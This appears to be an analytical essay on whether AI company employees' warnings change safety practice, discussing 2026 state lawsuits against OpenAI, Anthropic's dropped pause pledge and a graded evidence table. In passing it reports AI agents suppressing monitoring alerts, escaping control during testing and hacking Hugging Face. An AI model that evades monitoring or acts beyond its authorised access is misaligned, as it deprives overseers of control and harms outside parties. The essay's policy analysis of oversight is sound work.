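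The California Attorney General writes in the complaint's introduction that, as "current and former employees of OpenAI have noted," there is "a meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating capabilities will lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Christiano used exactly the same words in his September 2026 post, so he is probably the source, although others may have repeated the sentence. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now sits on the foundation's board, so he is a former employee and a current director, not a current employee. His post publicly explained why he had joined the board and was not whistleblowing. He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, but he thought that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track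 to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In a footnote he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs.

The quotation adds little to the legal case, since both claims would stand without it. It comes in the ninth paragraph, after the main allegations, and serves to show that the matter is urgent. The first claim depends on whether OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were true, and the second on whether its testing endangered people. To support them, Bonta relies on the incidents, OpenAI's promises and its admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also uses the company's publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes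 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Employees' factual reports could matter more than forecasts. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", and the two employees' emails about poor monitoring would support that claim much more directly than Christiano's estimate of the danger to humanity. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. California's general whistleblower statute should protect an employee who does, and the lawsuit names the laws she would need to believe were broken.

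Florida's suit makes more pointed use of what researchers reported. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state claims that OpenAI allocated only 1 to 2%, and that researchers said the work was running on older technology and the least powerful chips. If the claim is true, the team got at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. This is still an allegation, which OpenAI's records could prove or disprove. The Florida Attorney General bases everything except OpenAI's public statements on "information and belief", which means the state thinks it is true but has no direct knowledge of it.

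Neither lawsuit is known to have changed how OpenAI tests its models. In the NPR interview *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) says the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thinks a judge in the California case could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Ho also thinks the case could produce a fuller account of events through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Myrow, who has covered other cases against technology companies, adds that the public may not get that account if the parties settle before trial.

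The fines may not deter OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and fined both named defendants for each, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order that delayed its next model could cost more than either.

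OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. The first point has some merit, because the company's own disclosures supplied part of the case against it. If disclosure mainly brings lawsuits, rivals may disclose less, and the state would then depend more on employees for information.

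### When companies did not give way

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's staff is unusually safety-minded, so if employees' opinions could hold any company to an expensive promise, they would probably do so there.

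The episode is incomplete evidence about the effect of employee speech, though, because it is not known how many employees objected before the change, or whether any of them persuaded Anthropic to keep other parts of the policy. Employees may have agreed that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. The change shows that competition can make a company abandon a promise, but not necessarily that Anthropic overrode its staff. Coxon's resignation seven months later is not known to have led Anthropic to restore the pledge.

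OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a more direct example of haste, but the evidence comes mostly from people suing the company. Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges, in a complaint on behalf of a ChatGPT user, that Altman knowingly brought the launch forward and deliberately bypassed critical safety protocols. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI that month, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Saunders also complained of an attitude of releasing things first and fixing them later, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). These remarks fit the allegation, but they were about OpenAI's general approach and do not prove that anyone objected to this launch and was overruled.

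The internal argument was clearer before Astra's release in September 2026. Balesni and some colleagues had proposed avoiding designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to oversee than its predecessor's, and the company then began releasing the model. Although the proposal was about future designs as much as this one, and OpenAI may have thought its other safeguards adequate, it did not stop the release.

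After OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues in October, its head of research wrote in a memo that being able to check a model's reasoning step by step was of the utmost importance. An employee might find this encouraging, but OpenAI's next few models would be better evidence of whether the argument has changed the company's conduct. It will have done so if OpenAI gives up a more powerful design because humans cannot monitor it.

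The public record leaves out most cases where employees persuaded their company through ordinary internal argument, and probably many where they failed, since an employee who loses an argument often just goes back to work.

### Do companies yield because they fear losing talent?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks public criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

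The argument is attractive because researchers can leave much faster than a legislature can pass a law. OpenAI explained its 2024 reversal on exit agreements by saying the old terms did not reflect "the company we want to be", according to The Independent's *OpenAI workers warn that AI could cause ‘human extinction’*. A company worried about its reputation among staff might well say that. Coxon is another example. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly for safety reasons, although he then left Anthropic too.

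In the strongest demonstration of this power, however, staff used it against a board whose job was to restrain the chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff said they might leave for Microsoft, and he was soon back. Staff who threaten to leave together can clearly decide who runs an AI company. But fear of losing talent makes a company do what its talent wants, which may be a higher share price.

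Wiblin gives the recent example of a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under it, the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to one federal court and proved that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. The bill would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law.

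By Wiblin's account, the concession was limited. Anthropic seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt the training or use of a model. Most of the criticism he describes came from outside the company, and he was still urging Anthropic's staff to speak up. The case shows that Anthropic responds to criticism from people whose opinion it values, but not that it feared resignations.

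How far the talent argument goes depends on how much the precaution costs the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each researcher who leaves costs $5 million to replace. Rewriting a draft bill costs the company very little, so the fear of a single resignation might be enough. Skipping the precaution in the deterrence model gained the company $30 million, so it would take more than six resignations to make that precaution worthwhile. A six-month halt that cost $1 billion would take more than 200. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" could probably supply that many at more than one company if they all quit together. But signing alongside the chief scientist costs a researcher almost nothing, so it is weak evidence that she would quit, which can cost her millions.

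OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff fits these calculations better than it fits a general fear of losing staff. After the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, the company disbanded the team instead of offering its remaining members more resources. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, knowing that colleagues would notice. It may have believed they had committed a serious breach, but a company very afraid of losing talent would at least have given its remaining staff a fuller explanation.

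The talent argument is also weaker when researchers see little difference between employers. A researcher can punish OpenAI by moving to Anthropic if she thinks Anthropic is more careful. If she thinks, as Coxon did, that neither company is acting responsibly, she can only leave the field, which few people will do. Her employer then has little to fear from her disapproval unless she persuades many colleagues to leave too.

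A better test would use figures that companies already have. If companies make concessions to attract and keep talent, the share of candidates who accept job offers should fall after a scandal, and companies should concede more when it falls further. Comparing safety researchers with other engineers would also show whether the people who care most about a scandal are those whose departure would hurt the company most. Until someone publishes such figures, the talent argument explains small concessions well, but it is doubtful that it explains large ones.

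### Speaking without new protection

Most of these people spoke without any new legal protection. The former employees who wrote to Bonta did so before SB 53 existed. SB 53 was in force when Coxon resigned, but it probably did not protect him, because he worked on pretraining and addressed the public. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were safer because there were many of them and executives signed too, and Christiano spoke as a director.

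The episodes therefore show what speech can achieve when people are already willing to speak. Legal protection would matter most to people who are not, such as an engineer who still needs her job and knows about one badly monitored test. Her warning might achieve more than Coxon's because a regulator could check it, or less because nobody would read a post by someone unknown.

The table grades the evidence that employees' speech caused each change. "Strong" means that speech was probably the main cause, "moderate" that it probably contributed, and "weak" that the change could easily have happened without it. The last three rows cover cases where a company did not give way, so their grades are for the evidence that staff objected and failed.

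| Episode | What the company did, and how soon | Main rival explanation | Conduct or words? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI dropped most of the terms within a week | None as good | Conduct | Strong |
| Restructuring, 2025 | OpenAI left its nonprofit in control about two weeks after the letter | Pressure from two attorneys general | Conduct, with an uncertain effect on safety | Moderate |
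| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Executives already agreed | Words | Weak |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Amodei published his essay four days later; outside assessors followed in one to two months | The summer's accidents, and Amodei's earlier views | Words on pace, conduct on assessors | Moderate for the timing, weak for the content |
| OpenAI's training pauses, July to September 2026 | OpenAI stopped some training soon after accidents | The accidents | Conduct | Weak |
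| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn 2026 | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it | Criticism from outsiders | Words so far | Weak |
| California's lawsuit, November 2026 | OpenAI disputed the claims | The case rests mainly on incidents and OpenAI's own statements | No known change yet | Weak |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped it | Staff may have agreed | Conduct, towards less caution | Weak |
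| Emails about poor monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI added no extra security, by the employees' account | Executives wanted to release models on time | No change until after the attack | Strong |
| Release of Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI went ahead | It may have thought its other safeguards adequate | No change | Moderate |
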